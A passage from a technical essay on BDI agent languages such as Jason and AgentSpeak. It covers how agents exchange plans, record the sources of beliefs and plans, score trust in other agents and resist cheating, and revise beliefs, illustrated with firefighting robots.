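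The retrieval policy matters even more in this example. Under "noLocal", r3 would not have asked r4 for a plan, because it had a relevant plan of its own. Relevance depends only on the trigger, so this holds even when the route is blocked and r3's plan can't run. Unlike "always", "noLocal" therefore preserves the cases in which the programmer wanted the agent to hold back. It also makes "replace" much less dangerous, because an agent that asks only when it has no relevant plan has nothing to replace.

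"NoLocal" offers no such protection for events that are new to the agent, such as r3's gas main, because the agent has no plan of its own to use instead of the borrowed one. If r3 adds the borrowed plan to its library, it stops asking about gas mains and won't receive a corrected version. An agent that combines "noLocal" with "discard" asks again each time, which takes more messages but lets trusted agents send a better plan.

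All of this depends on the list of trusted agents, which covers less than it appears to. Mascardi and colleagues leave the sources of plans out of their description of how an agent searches for plans. They argue that if every agent starts with only its own plans and trust is transitive, then every plan an agent obtains comes from a trusted source. But trust often isn't transitive. r3 may have good reason to trust what r4 knows about fires, but no reason to trust the agents r4 trusts. If r4 has borrowed a plan from r9, r3 can receive it from r4 without trusting r9.

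### What the CooL-AgentSpeak experiments found

Agents that use different vocabularies also need a program to compare their ontologies (formal descriptions of the concepts each agent uses) and estimate which concepts correspond. In one demonstration by Mascardi and colleagues, an agent called Alice has to prepare short pasta but has no plan for it. Another agent, Barbara, has a plan for pasta. The program matches "short pasta" to "pasta" with a confidence of 0.67, and Barbara's interpreter rewrites the plan in Alice's terms before sending it. Alice then cooks penne for eight minutes, following a plan that no programmer wrote in that form.

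In their main experiments, published in 2014, Mascardi and colleagues built three pairs of agents that used ontologies from biomedicine, business documents and finance. The first agent in each pair had to achieve 20 subgoals. It had no plan for six of them, so it could succeed only by borrowing its partner's plans. The researchers tested both retrieval policies with "add" and "replace", but not "discard", and used two matching programs.

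The exchange worked as designed. The first agent requested a plan a second time with "always" and "add", even though it had already stored it, but asked only once with "noLocal". It used its partner's plan for the root of a tooth instead of its own with "always" and "replace".

Obtaining a plan took 48 to 122 milliseconds on average. The whole set of subgoals took less than 0.4 seconds under "noLocal" and about 21 seconds under "always" with a two-second timeout. Nearly all of the difference was waiting time, because a partner with nothing to offer sent no reply and each of the ten unsuccessful requests ran until the timeout expired. Cutting the timeout to 50 milliseconds caused failures in the biomedical scenario because some plans arrived too late. Mascardi and colleagues recommend "noLocal" for its speed, unless an application needs the alternative. It is also the safer policy for an agent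 that already has good plans.

Matching was much less reliable than the exchange itself. Precision, the share of proposed correspondences that were correct according to a reference list, ranged from 1.00 for one program on the financial ontologies to 0.25 for the other on the business documents. An agent that relies on a wrong match may install a good plan for the wrong event. Mascardi and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants to keep money safe. It borrows a plan to put the money in the nearest bank, then borrows another that leaves it on a river bank. They intended to let programmers mark some events as sensitive, so that the agent would avoid matching those events or borrowing plans for them.

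The partners in these experiments supplied plans the researchers had prepared for the task, so the results show that borrowing works between honest agents but don't measure what a bad plan could do. Mascardi and Ancona acknowledge that Coo-BDI needs much more work before anyone uses it where safety and security are serious concerns. They point to a system by Stefania Costantini and colleagues in which an agent checks whether new knowledge is useful before incorporating it, and may reject it.

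### Asking for a plan without installing it

Current versions of Jason allow such an evaluation, because an agent can inspect the answer to an askHow message before adding any plan to its library. According to the Jason documentation, the agent does this by sending the message with an extra argument, a variable that receives the list of plans. Jason suspends the intention that sent the message until the reply arrives.

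This gives r3's programmer a step between receiving a plan and being able to run it, which the formal rules don't provide. For the gas main, r3 could request plans from r4, show them to r2, and install one only if r2 agrees. But the programmer has to use the extra argument. Without it, the answer arrives as an ordinary tellHow message, and the default handling adds the plans to the library.

The programmer also has to deal with plans that r3 never requested, because an unsolicited tellHow message still goes straight into the library if socAcc returns true. Jason's socAcc method can recognise a reply, so a firefighter could refuse every plan it didn't ask for and still learn how to shut off the gas by asking.

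## Why is it hard to record who supplied a plan?

Jason's developers introduced annotations when they added messages to the language, because beliefs could then come from other agents and their sources had to be recorded. The interpreter records the source of a belief automatically. For plans, the formal rules record no source, and the practical versions record a name, but often not the one an investigator would want.

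### How a belief carries its sources

The square brackets after a belief can hold the names of the agents that sent it, "percept" if the agent perceived it itself, or "self" if one of the agent's own plans added it. Jason calls "self" beliefs "mental notes", because agents use them to remind themselves of things. JaKtA, a later agent language modelled on Jason, also distinguishes "self" from "percept". If r9 tells r3 that the stairwell is blocked and r3 then sees the obstruction, r3 holds one belief with two sources, blocked(stairwell)[r9, percept].

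Vieira and colleagues define exactly when a belief meets a plan's demand for particular sources. A condition p[s₁, …, sₙ] follows from the belief base if the belief base contains some belief q[t₁, …, tₘ] such that

1. filling in the variables of p makes it identical to q, and
2. {s₁, …, sₙ} ⊆ {t₁, …, tₘ}.

The two-witness example uses the condition cheating(Person)[witness1, witness2]. The belief cheating(husband)[witness1] doesn't satisfy it because witness2 isn't among its sources. A belief from both witnesses and a third would still satisfy it, since a belief may have more sources than the condition names. The same test applies to triggers, so a plan triggered by +blocked(S)[percept] responds when the agent perceives that S is blocked, but not when another agent reports it.

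Vieira and colleagues describe the two witnesses as independent, but the test can't detect whether one got the story from the other, as when r1 repeats r9's report. The sources also form a set, without order or dates, so r3 can't tell from the belief whether r9 spoke a minute ago or last month. And a sender's name suggests, but doesn't prove, that the sender believed the statement when it sent it, since the sender may have been lying.

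### Plans without a provider

The tell-how rule puts a plan into the library without the sender's name. Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that an agent therefore can't consider who provided a plan when deciding whether to use it. They leave a better formal treatment of sources, particularly for exchanged plans, to future work.

Jason handles this with the plan's label. A label is a predicate, so it can carry annotations just as a belief can. A plan from r9, for example, might have the label l1[source(r9)]. Programmers can add other annotations, such as the plan's expected payoff or chance of success. Bordini and Hübner list annotated labels among Jason's features and say that elaborate selection functions can use them. A programmer could write S_Ap, the function that chooses among applicable plans, so that it picks r3's own plans over borrowed ones.

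That preference would not have kept r3 out of the blocked corridor, because r9's plan was the only applicable one. In the formal rules, S_Ap picks a plan from a set that is never empty, so it would have picked r9's. To prevent this, the programmer would have to let S_Ap reject every candidate, or remove untrusted plans before S_Ap runs. The plan's own context can't be relied on to exclude it, since whoever wrote the plan also wrote the context.

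CooL-AgentSpeak gives each plan an optional src field for recording its source. The field can hold either "self" or a list of agents, but not both, so if r9 sent r3 a plan that r3's programmer had already written, it couldn't record both sources. The rules for finding plans don't use the field, and Mascardi and colleagues say that using it properly would take more sophisticated policies.

### The same plan from two agents

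If r4 sends r3 a plan that r9 has already supplied, r3's library doesn't change, because the library is a set in the formal version. A single untell-how message can still delete the plan.

Jason keeps one copy of a plan and lists its suppliers in the label. According to Jason's *Class PlanLibrary*, adding a plan that is already in the library only adds a new source, so a plan l1 supplied by both r9 and r4 is labelled l1[source(r9), source(r4)]. Removing the plan under r9's name then removes only that source, and the plan stays in the library under r4's name.

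This makes sense if r4 tested the plan or wrote it independently, but r4 may have got it from r9. Suppose the commander learns that r9's plans are dangerous, and r3 removes everything that r9 supplied. The plan for leaving the hose at the door stays in the library because r4 delivered it too. r3 then has to remove the plan by its label alone, which the library also allows, or under each source in turn.

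The opposite mistake is possible in CooL-AgentSpeak, where the agent that supplies a plan may rewrite it in the receiver's vocabulary. The rewritten copy is no longer equal to the original, so the library could store two versions of one author's plan as separate entries with different sources.

### Passing a plan on

The recorded source of a delivered plan is the agent that sent the message. When r9 gives a plan to r4 and r4 gives it to r3, r4's library records r9 as the source and r3's library records r4, so r9's name doesn't reach r3.

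r9's name may be lost before r4 even sends the plan. Jason's .plan_label action fetches a plan by its label so that the agent can inspect it or send it to someone. In the March revision by jomifred (2009), the action copies the plan and deletes the sources from the copy's label. r4 therefore sends a copy without r9's name, although the plan in its own library still has it. The current documentation, Jason's *Class plan_label*, doesn't mention sources, so a programmer who depends on them should test what the installed version returns.

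Deleting the sources has some justification, because "self" means whichever agent owns the library. If r4 sent r3 one of its own plans with the label intact, and r3's interpreter kept that label, the plan would appear to be r3's own. A better method would replace "self" with the sender's name and keep the rest.

Inspecting a requested plan before installing it is worthwhile but has a similar weakness. In Jason, r3 would inspect r4's plan and then add it with the action .add_plan. If r3's programmer doesn't name a source, the plan gets the default source, "self", and r4's plan looks like r3's own.

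Jason can record something closer to authorship for plans loaded from disk. Jason's *Class remove_plan* gives an example that removes all plans annotated with the file they came from, url("file:g.asl"). Plans that an agent receives by message have no source file to record.

### How r9's claim becomes r3's own

Even a correct label would not solve the whole problem, because it stays on the plan while the plan's effects spread. When a running plan reaches an instruction +b, the rule for adding beliefs makes two changes:

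- Beliefs′ = Beliefs + b[self]
- Events′ = Events ∪ {⟨+b[self], ⊤⟩}

Here "self" means only that r3 was running the plan. Neither change records who supplied the plan. The ⊤ also marks the event as belonging to no intention, so the event doesn't link the new belief to the plan that added it. Subgoals are easier to trace because, when a plan adopts a subgoal, the event carries the whole intention, including that plan.

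The missing name matters once r3 talks to others. Suppose two brigades share a building and have agreed to close a stairwell only if a robot from each brigade reports it blocked. The commander, r2, has a plan that requires both reports. r3 has a plan, borrowed from r9, for getting upstairs, and one of its own for reporting obstructions:

```
r2's plan:      +blocked(S) : blocked(S)[r3, r9] <- close(S).
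r9's plan:      +!go_up : true <- +blocked(stairwell); climb(ladder).
r3's own plan:  +blocked(S)[self] : true <- .send(r2, tell, blocked(S)).
```

r9's plan dates from a day when the stairwell really was blocked. r3's programmer restricted the reporting plan to the source "self" so that r3 would not pass on hearsay.

1. r2 orders r3 upstairs. r9's plan is the only one that applies, so r3 runs it.
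2. The first instruction gives r3 the belief blocked(stairwell)[self].
3. This triggers r3's reporting plan, which tells r2. The commander now holds blocked(stairwell)[r3].
4. r9, which hasn't checked the stairwell since, tells r2 the same thing. The belief becomes blocked(stairwell)[r3, r9].
5. The condition in r2's plan holds, and r2 closes a stairwell that someone cleared yesterday.

Both reports go back to r9. r3 has never looked at the stairwell.

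If r9 had sent r3 the claim in an ordinary tell message, r3 would have stored blocked(stairwell)[r9]. Its reporting plan would not have run, and r2 would have had only one report. r9 accidentally bypassed a precaution that works against hearsay by putting the claim inside a plan. r2 can't discover the mistake by asking r3, because r3's belief base lists the source as "self".

The programmer could have restricted the reporting plan to "percept" instead. But r3 would then never report a conclusion it reached by reasoning, such as that a stairwell is blocked because the floor above has collapsed. Even "percept" may not be secure in Jason. Jason's *Class add_annot* describes an action that attaches any annotation to a belief, with source(jomi) as its example. A programmer can use it to restore a provider's name, and a borrowed plan could use it to attach a false one.

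The plans that Vieira and colleagues wrote for reaching a shared belief have the same effect by design. Suppose ag1 tells ag2 a statement b and then asks ag2 to share the belief. If ag2 doesn't yet hold b with the source "self", its plan adds that source. ag2 now holds b[ag1, self], which would pass a test that required both sources, even though ag2's only evidence was ag1's statement. This is fine for keeping two agents in agreement, but "self" adds no independent evidence for b.

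### Author, provider, forwarder and executor

The word "source" covers several roles. Suppose r9's programmer wrote the plan for getting upstairs, r9 gave it to r6, r6 gave it to r4, and r4 gave it to r3, which ran it.

| Role | In this example | What the name is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Author | r9's programmer | finding other plans that may contain the same mistake |
| Forwarder | r6, and then r4 | finding other agents that may have a copy, or may have altered it |
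| Provider to r3 | r4 | deciding whom to ask next time |
| Executor | r3 | knowing whose motors and permissions the plan used |

A single tag records only the nearest of these. The plan in r3's library is tagged r4, the provider. The belief that the plan adds is tagged "self", meaning the executor, r3, and r2's copy of that belief is tagged r3. To find r6, an investigator would have to read r4's library, and to find r9 they would have to read r6's. They couldn't trace the plan all the way back if either robot had since deleted it, and even a complete trace would lead to r9, not to the person who programmed it.

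### Nested annotations

A nested annotation records a chain of senders. If r9 tells r3 that the stairwell is blocked and r3 tells r2, r2 can store blocked(stairwell)[r3[r9]]. Vieira and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it out of their formal account. Jason supports nested annotations. Its built-in actions include .add_nested_source, and the interpreter's core code, which Hubner revised in 2015, imports that action.

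With nesting, r2 could recognise simple repetition. If r3 relays r9's claim and r9 also sends it directly, the sources are r9 and r3[r9], which share the innermost name r9. The subset test would also have to change, because it checks only whether certain names are present. A test for independent witnesses has to count distinct innermost names, of which this example has one.

r2 would be relying on r3 for the inner name, however. The delivery rule guarantees that r3 sent the message, but short of a signature from r9, nothing guarantees that r9 ever made the claim. r3 could invent a witness, or leave one out.

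r3 might also drop the name by accident. In Jason, matching one variable against another can strip a statement of its annotations. If Y holds p[a1, a3], matching X[a1] against Y succeeds but gives X the value p, with no annotations. A plan that picks out statements from r9 this way and forwards X sends them without r9's name. The documentation itself calls the current implementation "somewhat inconsistent" on this point and discusses alternatives.

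Nesting alone would not have kept the stairwell open, because r3's belief had the source "self". r2 would have stored the sources r9 and r3[self] and counted two origins, because their innermost names differ. For nesting to help, the rule for adding beliefs would also have to record who supplied the plan. If the plan had come through r6 and r4, its label would need a nested source too.

### What a full record would cost

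Recording provenance in full would require changing most of the interpreter's rules. A belief that a plan adds can depend on whoever supplied the plan, whoever supplied the triggering event, and the sources of every belief that made the plan's context true. Suppose r3 runs a plan from r4 because of a report from r1, and the plan applies only because of something r2 said. Any belief the plan adds then depends on r1, r2 and r4.

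Writing these names in the usual brackets would misstate how the belief depends on them. Under the subset test, [r1, r2, r4] means that three agents back the belief and any one of them would be enough, but here the belief is in doubt if any one of the three was wrong. A two-witness test would accept the belief because several agents are listed for it, even though each added agent is another way for it to be wrong. The notation needs separate ways to write "r1 or r2" and "r1 and r2", and every rule that combines beliefs has to preserve the distinction.

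Subgoals need the same treatment. Jason partly supports this, since a plan can attach annotations to a goal it adopts. If X holds g[a], the instruction !X[b] produces the event +!g[a,b]. But the plan's author has to write that instruction, and a stranger has no reason to include it in plans that r3 wants to trace. The interpreter would therefore have to pass the annotations along itself, whatever the plan's body contained.

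Within one agent, the computing time may be manageable. Alechina, Bordini and colleagues, in *Automating Belief Revision for AgentSpeak*, describe a polynomial-time algorithm for belief revision, which also involves working out which beliefs depend on which others. Between agents, the record can grow much faster. In a team of five where every agent forwards each version of a statement to everyone not yet named in it, the statement can travel from one agent to another by 16 routes. In a team of ten there are 109,601 routes, each with its own nested annotation and all with the same origin. Keeping only the origin and the latest sender reduces this to nine entries but omits the forwarders in between. From any such record, the receiver can also see whom the sender has been talking to, which two brigades might prefer to keep private.

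A much easier fix would change only the rule for adding beliefs, so that it writes the provider's name instead of "self" whenever a borrowed plan is running. The interpreter can get that name from the plan's label if the label includes it. r3 would then have stored blocked(stairwell)[r9], its reporting plan would not have run, and r2 would have left the stairwell open.

But this change would break some honest plans, including those for reaching a shared belief. If ag2 received those plans from ag1, the first plan would add b with the source ag1, check whether b has the source "self", find that it does not, and add b again in an endless loop. Writing self[r9] and counting it as "self" would stop the loop, but it would also let r3's reporting plan run again. The shared-belief plans use "self" to check whether the agent has already made a note, while r3's reporting plan uses it to check whether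 r3 found something out for itself. These checks give different results when the plan is borrowed, so they need different tags.

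## How much trust is enough to accept a message?

A source annotation identifies the sender of a message to r3, but the social-acceptance function (SocAcc) still has to accept or reject the message based on that name. A table of names works badly for a robot nobody foresaw, or for one whose record changes. In Jason, socAcc could instead look up a trust score, a number that estimates how likely the sender is to be right or to behave well, and return true only if the score is above an acceptance threshold. The programmer then has to decide what the score measures and how high it must be.

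### Competence and willingness

Economists often treat trust as a probability that someone will do what we hope. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, object that a bare number hides what the decision rests on. In their model, which they first published in *Principles of trust for MAS* (1998), trust consists of beliefs about the other agent and its circumstances. The two central ones are that the agent is able to do the task and that it will actually do it. They combine these with a belief about opportunity:

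degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying them treats them as independent. Willingness is itself a product of two beliefs, that the agent intends to do the task and that it will stick to that intention.

Castelfranchi and Falcone were describing delegation, in which the other agent does the work. When r9 supplies a plan, r3 does the work, and r9's task is to provide a procedure that suits r3's building and equipment. The robot that sent the plan for leaving the hose at the door was willing to help but not competent at that task. A saboteur might be competent but unwilling to help, and use perfect knowledge of the building to write a plan that works in every drill and fails in a fire. Because the scores for competence and willingness are multiplied, a provider who scores 0.95 on one and 0.4 on the other scores only 0.38 overall.

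A false report can also come from ignorance or malice, but r3 can often detect it with one look, whatever the cause. With a plan, r3's best response depends on whether the sender's competence or willingness is low. Suppose r3 rates r9 at 0.5 for competence and 0.9 for willingness, and r6 the other way round. Multiplying the ratings gives both agents 0.45. Telling r9 about the hoses may well produce a better plan, whereas telling r6 would give a possible saboteur useful information. r3 still needs a single number to decide whether to admit the plan, but the separate ratings are worth keeping.

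### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a message is good. Let G be how much better off r3 is if it accepts a good message instead of discarding it, and L how much worse off it is if it accepts a bad one. Accepting is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when

p > L / (G + L)

For a report that r3 can easily check, G and L might both be 1, so the threshold is 0.5. For a plan that can do lasting harm, G might be 1 and L 9, which raises the threshold to 0.9.

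These values depend on the situation as well as the performative. If gas is leaking and r9 has the only plan for shutting it off, G might also be 9, which would bring the threshold back to 0.5. L depends on how long a bad plan would stay in the library. A plan that r3 would delete after one harmless failure has a much smaller L than one that misfires for months before anyone finds the fault.

Castelfranchi and Falcone add a ceiling on acceptable damage. If p is 0.95, accepting the harmful kind of plan is worth 0.5 on average, so by the formula r3 should accept it. An agent with a ceiling refuses if the possible loss is intolerable, no matter how unlikely the loss or how large the gain. There is a statistical case for the ceiling. If L were 999, the threshold would be 0.999, and r3 will rarely have enough experience of any sender to tell 0.999 from 0.99.

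### Counting good and bad experiences

Any method that yields a probability can supply the score, including a language model's judgement of the sender, but the simplest is to count. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, estimate the probability that a sender's next act will be good as

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

where r is the number of good experiences and s the number of bad ones. The formula is the mean of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible level of reliability is, given the counts. Before any experience the curve is flat and the estimate is 0.5.

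If r9 has been right eight times and wrong twice, its score is 9/12, or 0.75. SocAcc would admit its checkable report and refuse its plan. Putting the estimate into the threshold rule gives a simple condition for acceptance:

r + 1 > (s + 1) × L/G

For the plan, L/G is 9. A sender with no failures needs nine successes, because eight give exactly 0.9, which doesn't exceed the threshold. r9 has two failures, so it needs 27 successes. For each failure, a sender needs nine more successes before r3 will accept its plans, but only one more before r3 will accept its reports.

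A sender with two good experiences and no bad ones also scores 0.75, but based on much less evidence. The chance that its true reliability lies within 0.1 of the estimate is 34%, compared with 58% for r9. That difference doesn't change the average value of accepting now, but it affects whether r3 should gather more evidence first. Castelfranchi and Falcone advise stopping when further evidence isn't worth the resources needed to gather it.

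The beta model also treats a sender's reliability as fixed, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out. To allow for change, Jøsang and Ismail multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor before adding each new experience. This limits how high a sender's trust score can go. With a factor of 0.8, r never exceeds 5, however many good experiences there are, so the score stays below 0.86 and r3 never accepts a harmful kind of plan. A factor of 0.9 allows scores up to about 0.92.

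### Reports from other agents

r3 could reach a decision sooner by asking r4 about r9. If r4 reports 20 good experiences and no bad ones, r3 can add them to its own eight and two, and r9's score rises from 0.75 to 0.91. One report has just got r9's plan into the library.

Simple addition is right only if r4 tells the truth, r9 treats both robots alike, and the reports are independent, as with the two witnesses to a belief. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) presents a system in which an agent asks for reports only when it has too little experience of its own, and then discounts each report according to the reporter's past accuracy.

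TRAVOS first estimates ρ, the probability that the report is accurate. It divides the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals, such as fifths, and finds the one that contains the reported score. Here r4's report implies a score of 0.95, which is in the top fifth. TRAVOS then uses earlier occasions when r4 gave a rating in that fifth and r3 went on to deal with the agent concerned. It builds a beta distribution from the outcomes of those dealings, and ρ is the share of that distribution in the top fifth. If there were two such occasions and both went well, ρ is 0.49. If there were none, ρ is 0.2.

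The second step moves the report towards ignorance. E is the mean of the distribution that the report implies and σ is its standard deviation, while 0.5 and 0.29 are the values for the flat distribution:

- E′ = 0.5 + ρ(E − 0.5)
- σ′ = 0.29 + ρ(σ − 0.29)

TRAVOS converts E′ and σ′ back into counts and adds them to r3's own counts. With ρ at 0.49, r4's 20 good experiences count as about 3.4 good and 0.7 bad, and r9's score rises only to 0.77. Adjusting the standard deviation shrinks large counts the most, so r4 can't determine r9's score by claiming 5,000 good experiences.

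Teacy and colleagues tested this in a simulated market with 20 reporters and 101 providers, whose true reliability ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Liars reported the opposite of what they had found. A buyer who guessed 0.5 for every provider would be off by 0.25 on average. When half the reporters lied, TRAVOS did better than this guess and improved as the buyer gained experience of the reporters. A version of the beta system that discards unusual reports also beat the guess but did not improve. When all the reporters lied, both systems did worse than guessing, though TRAVOS was less affected.

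Even when half of the reports were honest, adding them to the buyer's own experience temporarily made its estimates worse if it had only ten past dealings with each reporter. With 20 dealings, the reports no longer made its estimates worse.

### Trusting the agents that carry out a plan

A sound plan from a good provider can still fail if it depends on other agents. To account for this, Griffiths and Luck, in *Cooperative Plan Selection Through Trust*, define the risk of relying on an agent as 1 divided by the trust in it, and add up the risks of all the steps that need help. The agent then picks the plan with the lowest weighted sum of cost and total risk, using weights chosen by its programmer.

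In the paper's warehouse example, a robot has to tag a box and store it. It can have another robot push the box, at a cost of 5, or carry the box itself, at a cost of 7, if there is free floor space. With equal weights, asking for help is better only if 5 + 1/trust is less than 7, so the robot's trust in its helper must be above 0.5.

This measure of risk works poorly when trust is high. If trust is a probability, raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the chance of failure tenfold, but the measured risk falls only from 1.11 to 1.01. For a step that could do lasting harm, r3 would do better to use the expected loss, (1 − p)L.

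Agents also use trust to choose partners. In *Annotating Cooperative Plans with Trusted Agents*, Griffiths, Luck and d'Inverno have an agent label each step of a plan with the most trusted agents that can perform it. It leaves out any agent below a minimum level of trust, and the minimum falls as the goal becomes more important, much as a larger G lowers the acceptance threshold. If no agent qualifies, the labelling fails, which Griffiths et al. consider better than relying on partners likely to break their word. For an important goal, the agent can list several candidates for each step in case some decline. But robots that agree to help and then learn they aren't needed may trust the requester less next time.

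The agent chooses its partners after it has selected a plan, and sometimes only when it is about to act, because circumstances may change in between. The trust score of a plan's provider may also change, so if the plan's label still names r4, r3 can check r4's current score before running the plan instead of relying on the score r4 had when the plan arrived.

### How well do trust scores withstand cheating?

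The tests of TRAVOS used providers whose behaviour never changed. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, simulated a market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random and a third followed a strategy. Buyers always reported honestly to one another, which favoured the trust systems. The table shows a cheater's average profit as a percentage of an honest seller's, so a figure above 100 means that cheating was more profitable than honesty.

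| Cheating strategy | Beta | TRAVOS | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheat at random | 63 | 58 | 0 |
| be honest on small sales, cheat on large ones | 126 | 225 | 35 |
| be honest for 45 days, then cheat for 15 before word spreads | 59 | 74 | 101 |
| cheat, then return under a new name | 229 | 310 | 292 |
| offer the same goods under many names | 307 | 318 | 521 |

Basic Trunits, an earlier proposal by Kerr and Cohen, makes each seller stake units of trust in proportion to the value of a sale. The seller gets the units back with a bonus if the buyer is satisfied and loses them otherwise.

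These figures don't carry over directly to r3. The buyers chose the seller with the highest score, however low it was, whereas r3 can refuse everyone. But the attacks themselves apply to messages, and the cheaters didn't need to know which trust system they faced.

### Behaving well until the stakes are high

*Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* (Salehi-Abari and White, 2010) proves that a sender can exploit a beta score forever. At a threshold of T, the sender can make up for each betrayal with T/(1 − T) good acts, which is nine when T is 0.9. This ratio equals L/G, so r3 would break even if every good act were worth as much to it as a good plan. But a sender who plans to cheat will choose good acts that take less effort, such as reporting open doors that r3 can already see. If it sends nine of these reports for every harmful plan, r3 gains almost nothing between losses.

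One response is to weight each experience by what was at stake, as Jøsang and Ismail suggest and Basic Trunits does. If a bad plan counts nine times as much as a report, the sender needs 81 accurate reports to recover from it. In Kerr and Cohen's market, this kind of weighting cut the profit from cheating on large sales to 35% of an honest seller's profit.

Salehi-Abari and White's own reply, a scheme called AER, makes trust harder to regain after each betrayal. Trust ranges from −1 to 1, and good acts raise it while bad ones lower it. Each betrayal reduces the reward for later good acts and increases the penalty for later bad ones. If the reward starts at 0.1, the penalty starts at 0.2, and the setting that controls how fast the penalty grows is 0.1, the sender needs 4 good acts to recover from its first betrayal, 8 from its second and 15 from its third. An honest sender who makes occasional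 mistakes also needs more good acts to recover each time. Neither reply prevents the first betrayal, which may be all that a saboteur wants.

Delay is a bigger problem with plans than it was in the market, where buyers discovered a fraud after 14 days. While a bad plan waits for its trigger, its provider can supply a dozen more because its record is still clean. In Basic Trunits, a seller can't stake the same units on two sales at once. Similarly, r3 could limit this risk by holding at most one untried plan from each provider.

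### Changing names

Both of those replies work only if the sender keeps its name. After one harmful plan, r9 would need 81 accurate reports under the weighted scheme, but if it returned as a newcomer called r12, it would need only nine. A new name also resets AER's penalties.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, show that cooperation can survive in communities where anyone can change identity if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have built a reputation. For r3, that could mean starting strangers well below 0.5, so that it trusts a new name less than most names with bad records. This would hurt honest strangers, whose good plans r3 would refuse. Friedman and Resnick prove that this harm is largely unavoidable. When players can change identity and sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation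 than the one with dues.

The solution is to make names harder to replace. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of slides on their paper, covers charging for identifiers and having players commit to one. Fire brigades could issue each robot a single certified identity. This is practical for a few hundred robots with known owners, but much less so for software that anyone can copy.

### Accomplices

Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly through honest sales and partly by rating each other. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

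Discarding unusual reports doesn't help when only accomplices have dealt with the sender, because then the lie is the majority view. With TRAVOS, r3 judges each reporter on that reporter's record, which works better for plans than for beliefs. Suppose r3 knows nothing about r9, and a robot it has never consulted reports 20 good experiences with r9. With ρ at 0.2, r9's score rises from 0.5 to 0.59, so one unknown accomplice can get a belief accepted. But the score never rises above about 0.74, however many unknown robots send the same report, so r3 still refuses the plan.

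A patient accomplice can get past this. If r4 first gives other robots 20 high ratings that all prove deserved, ρ rises to 0.99. One false report from r4 of 20 good experiences with r9 then brings trust in r9 to 0.95. TRAVOS would mark r4 down only after r3 had run the plan. Kerr and Cohen did not test collusion, so their figures don't cover this attack.

### Using a record on facts to vouch for plans

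Griffiths and Luck observe that an agent might trust another to look up products in a database but not to judge which is the best value. They still keep only one trust value per agent, because maintaining one for each task takes too much computation. In their later paper with d'Inverno, they add that it is often hard to tell which task made a joint effort fail.

Merging the records is dangerous for r3. If r9 has sent 50 accurate reports and no plans, a single record gives r9 a trust value of 0.98, well above the threshold for a plan. Teacy and colleagues recommend assessing each kind of obligation separately, which leaves r9 at 0.5 for plans. This is practical if r3 keeps just one record for tell and another for tell-how.

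Some of the evidence from reports should carry over to plans, since a robot that has told the truth 50 times is probably not hostile. Using Castelfranchi and Falcone's factors, r3 could estimate willingness from the reports, at 0.98, and competence from plans alone, at 0.5. The product is 0.49, so r3 still refuses.

Separate records leave r3 with little data, because plans arrive rarely and may run only once a month. The successes it records can also mislead. The plan for leaving the hose at the door works each time the south corridor is clear and the post has a hose, and r9 earns another good experience. Nine such successes would bring r9's record on plans to 0.91 without testing the plan when the corridor is blocked.

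## What can an agent do when something it accepted turns out to be wrong?

Even if r3 accepts reports only from senders with a trust score of 0.95, about one report in twenty will be false. Deleting a false report is easy once r3 has identified it. But by then r3 may have used its plans to draw conclusions from the report, and it will have stored them under the source "self". The theory of belief revision deals with what else the agent should delete.

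The theory has two main operations. *Contracting* a belief means removing it so that it no longer follows from the beliefs that remain. *Revising* means adding a new belief and removing enough old ones to avoid a contradiction.

### Two styles of giving up a belief

The best-known theory of belief revision, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It requires an agent to give up as little as possible. Another approach, reason maintenance, goes back to Jon Doyle's work in the late 1970s. The agent records its reasons for each belief and gives up the belief when none are left.

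Alechina and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that buys stocks. Another agent, ag1, tells the buyer that a company's sales are up. The buyer believes the company is well managed and ag1 is trustworthy, so one of its plans adds the belief that the stock is good to buy. Then the company fires a crooked chief executive, and the buyer stops believing the company is well managed. Under reason maintenance, it also stops believing the stock is good to buy, and it would do the same if it stopped trusting ag1. Under AGM, it still believes the stock is good to buy because nothing contradicts that belief.

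Reason maintenance is safer than AGM for anything that comes from other agents. If a conclusion rests on a single message, an agent that keeps the conclusion after rejecting the message is still under the sender's influence. One point in AGM's favor is that losing a reason for a belief doesn't make the belief false.

AGM also requires "recovery", which means that an agent that gives up a belief and later takes it back should regain every other belief it lost by giving it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives a counterexample. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then says that she did have a child. Recovery would restore the beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter, even though their only source is the novel. The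 algorithm that Alechina and colleagues built for Jason meets all of AGM's basic requirements for contraction except recovery, which seems a small loss.

### Treating plans as beliefs

That algorithm can work in either style, but it assumes that the agent's plans are correct. Jensen and Villadsen drop this assumption, because a wrong plan can lead from true beliefs to a false conclusion. Suppose r3 has a built-in plan that makes it believe a room is on fire whenever it sees smoke there. It sees smoke in rooms 1 and 2 and concludes that both are on fire. Then it looks into room 2 and sees that there is no fire. Deleting the belief about smoke would be pointless, since the smoke is there and r3's camera would soon restore the belief.

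Jensen and Villadsen therefore store plans alongside beliefs and give each item one or more *justifications*. A justification pairs the item with a list of supports, including the plan that produced it:

(fire(room2), [smoke(room2), smoke plan])

Anything the agent didn't derive, such as a percept or a message, has a justification with an empty list. The programmer ranks these independent items by source. Jensen and Villadsen use the following order:

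| Source | Quality |
|---|---|
| perception | 3 |
| the agent's own notes | 2 |
| built-in plans | 1 |
| communicated beliefs and plans | 0 |

For derived items, the agent computes the quality from the supports:

- the quality of a justification is the *lowest* quality among its supports
- the quality of a belief or plan is the *highest* quality among its justifications

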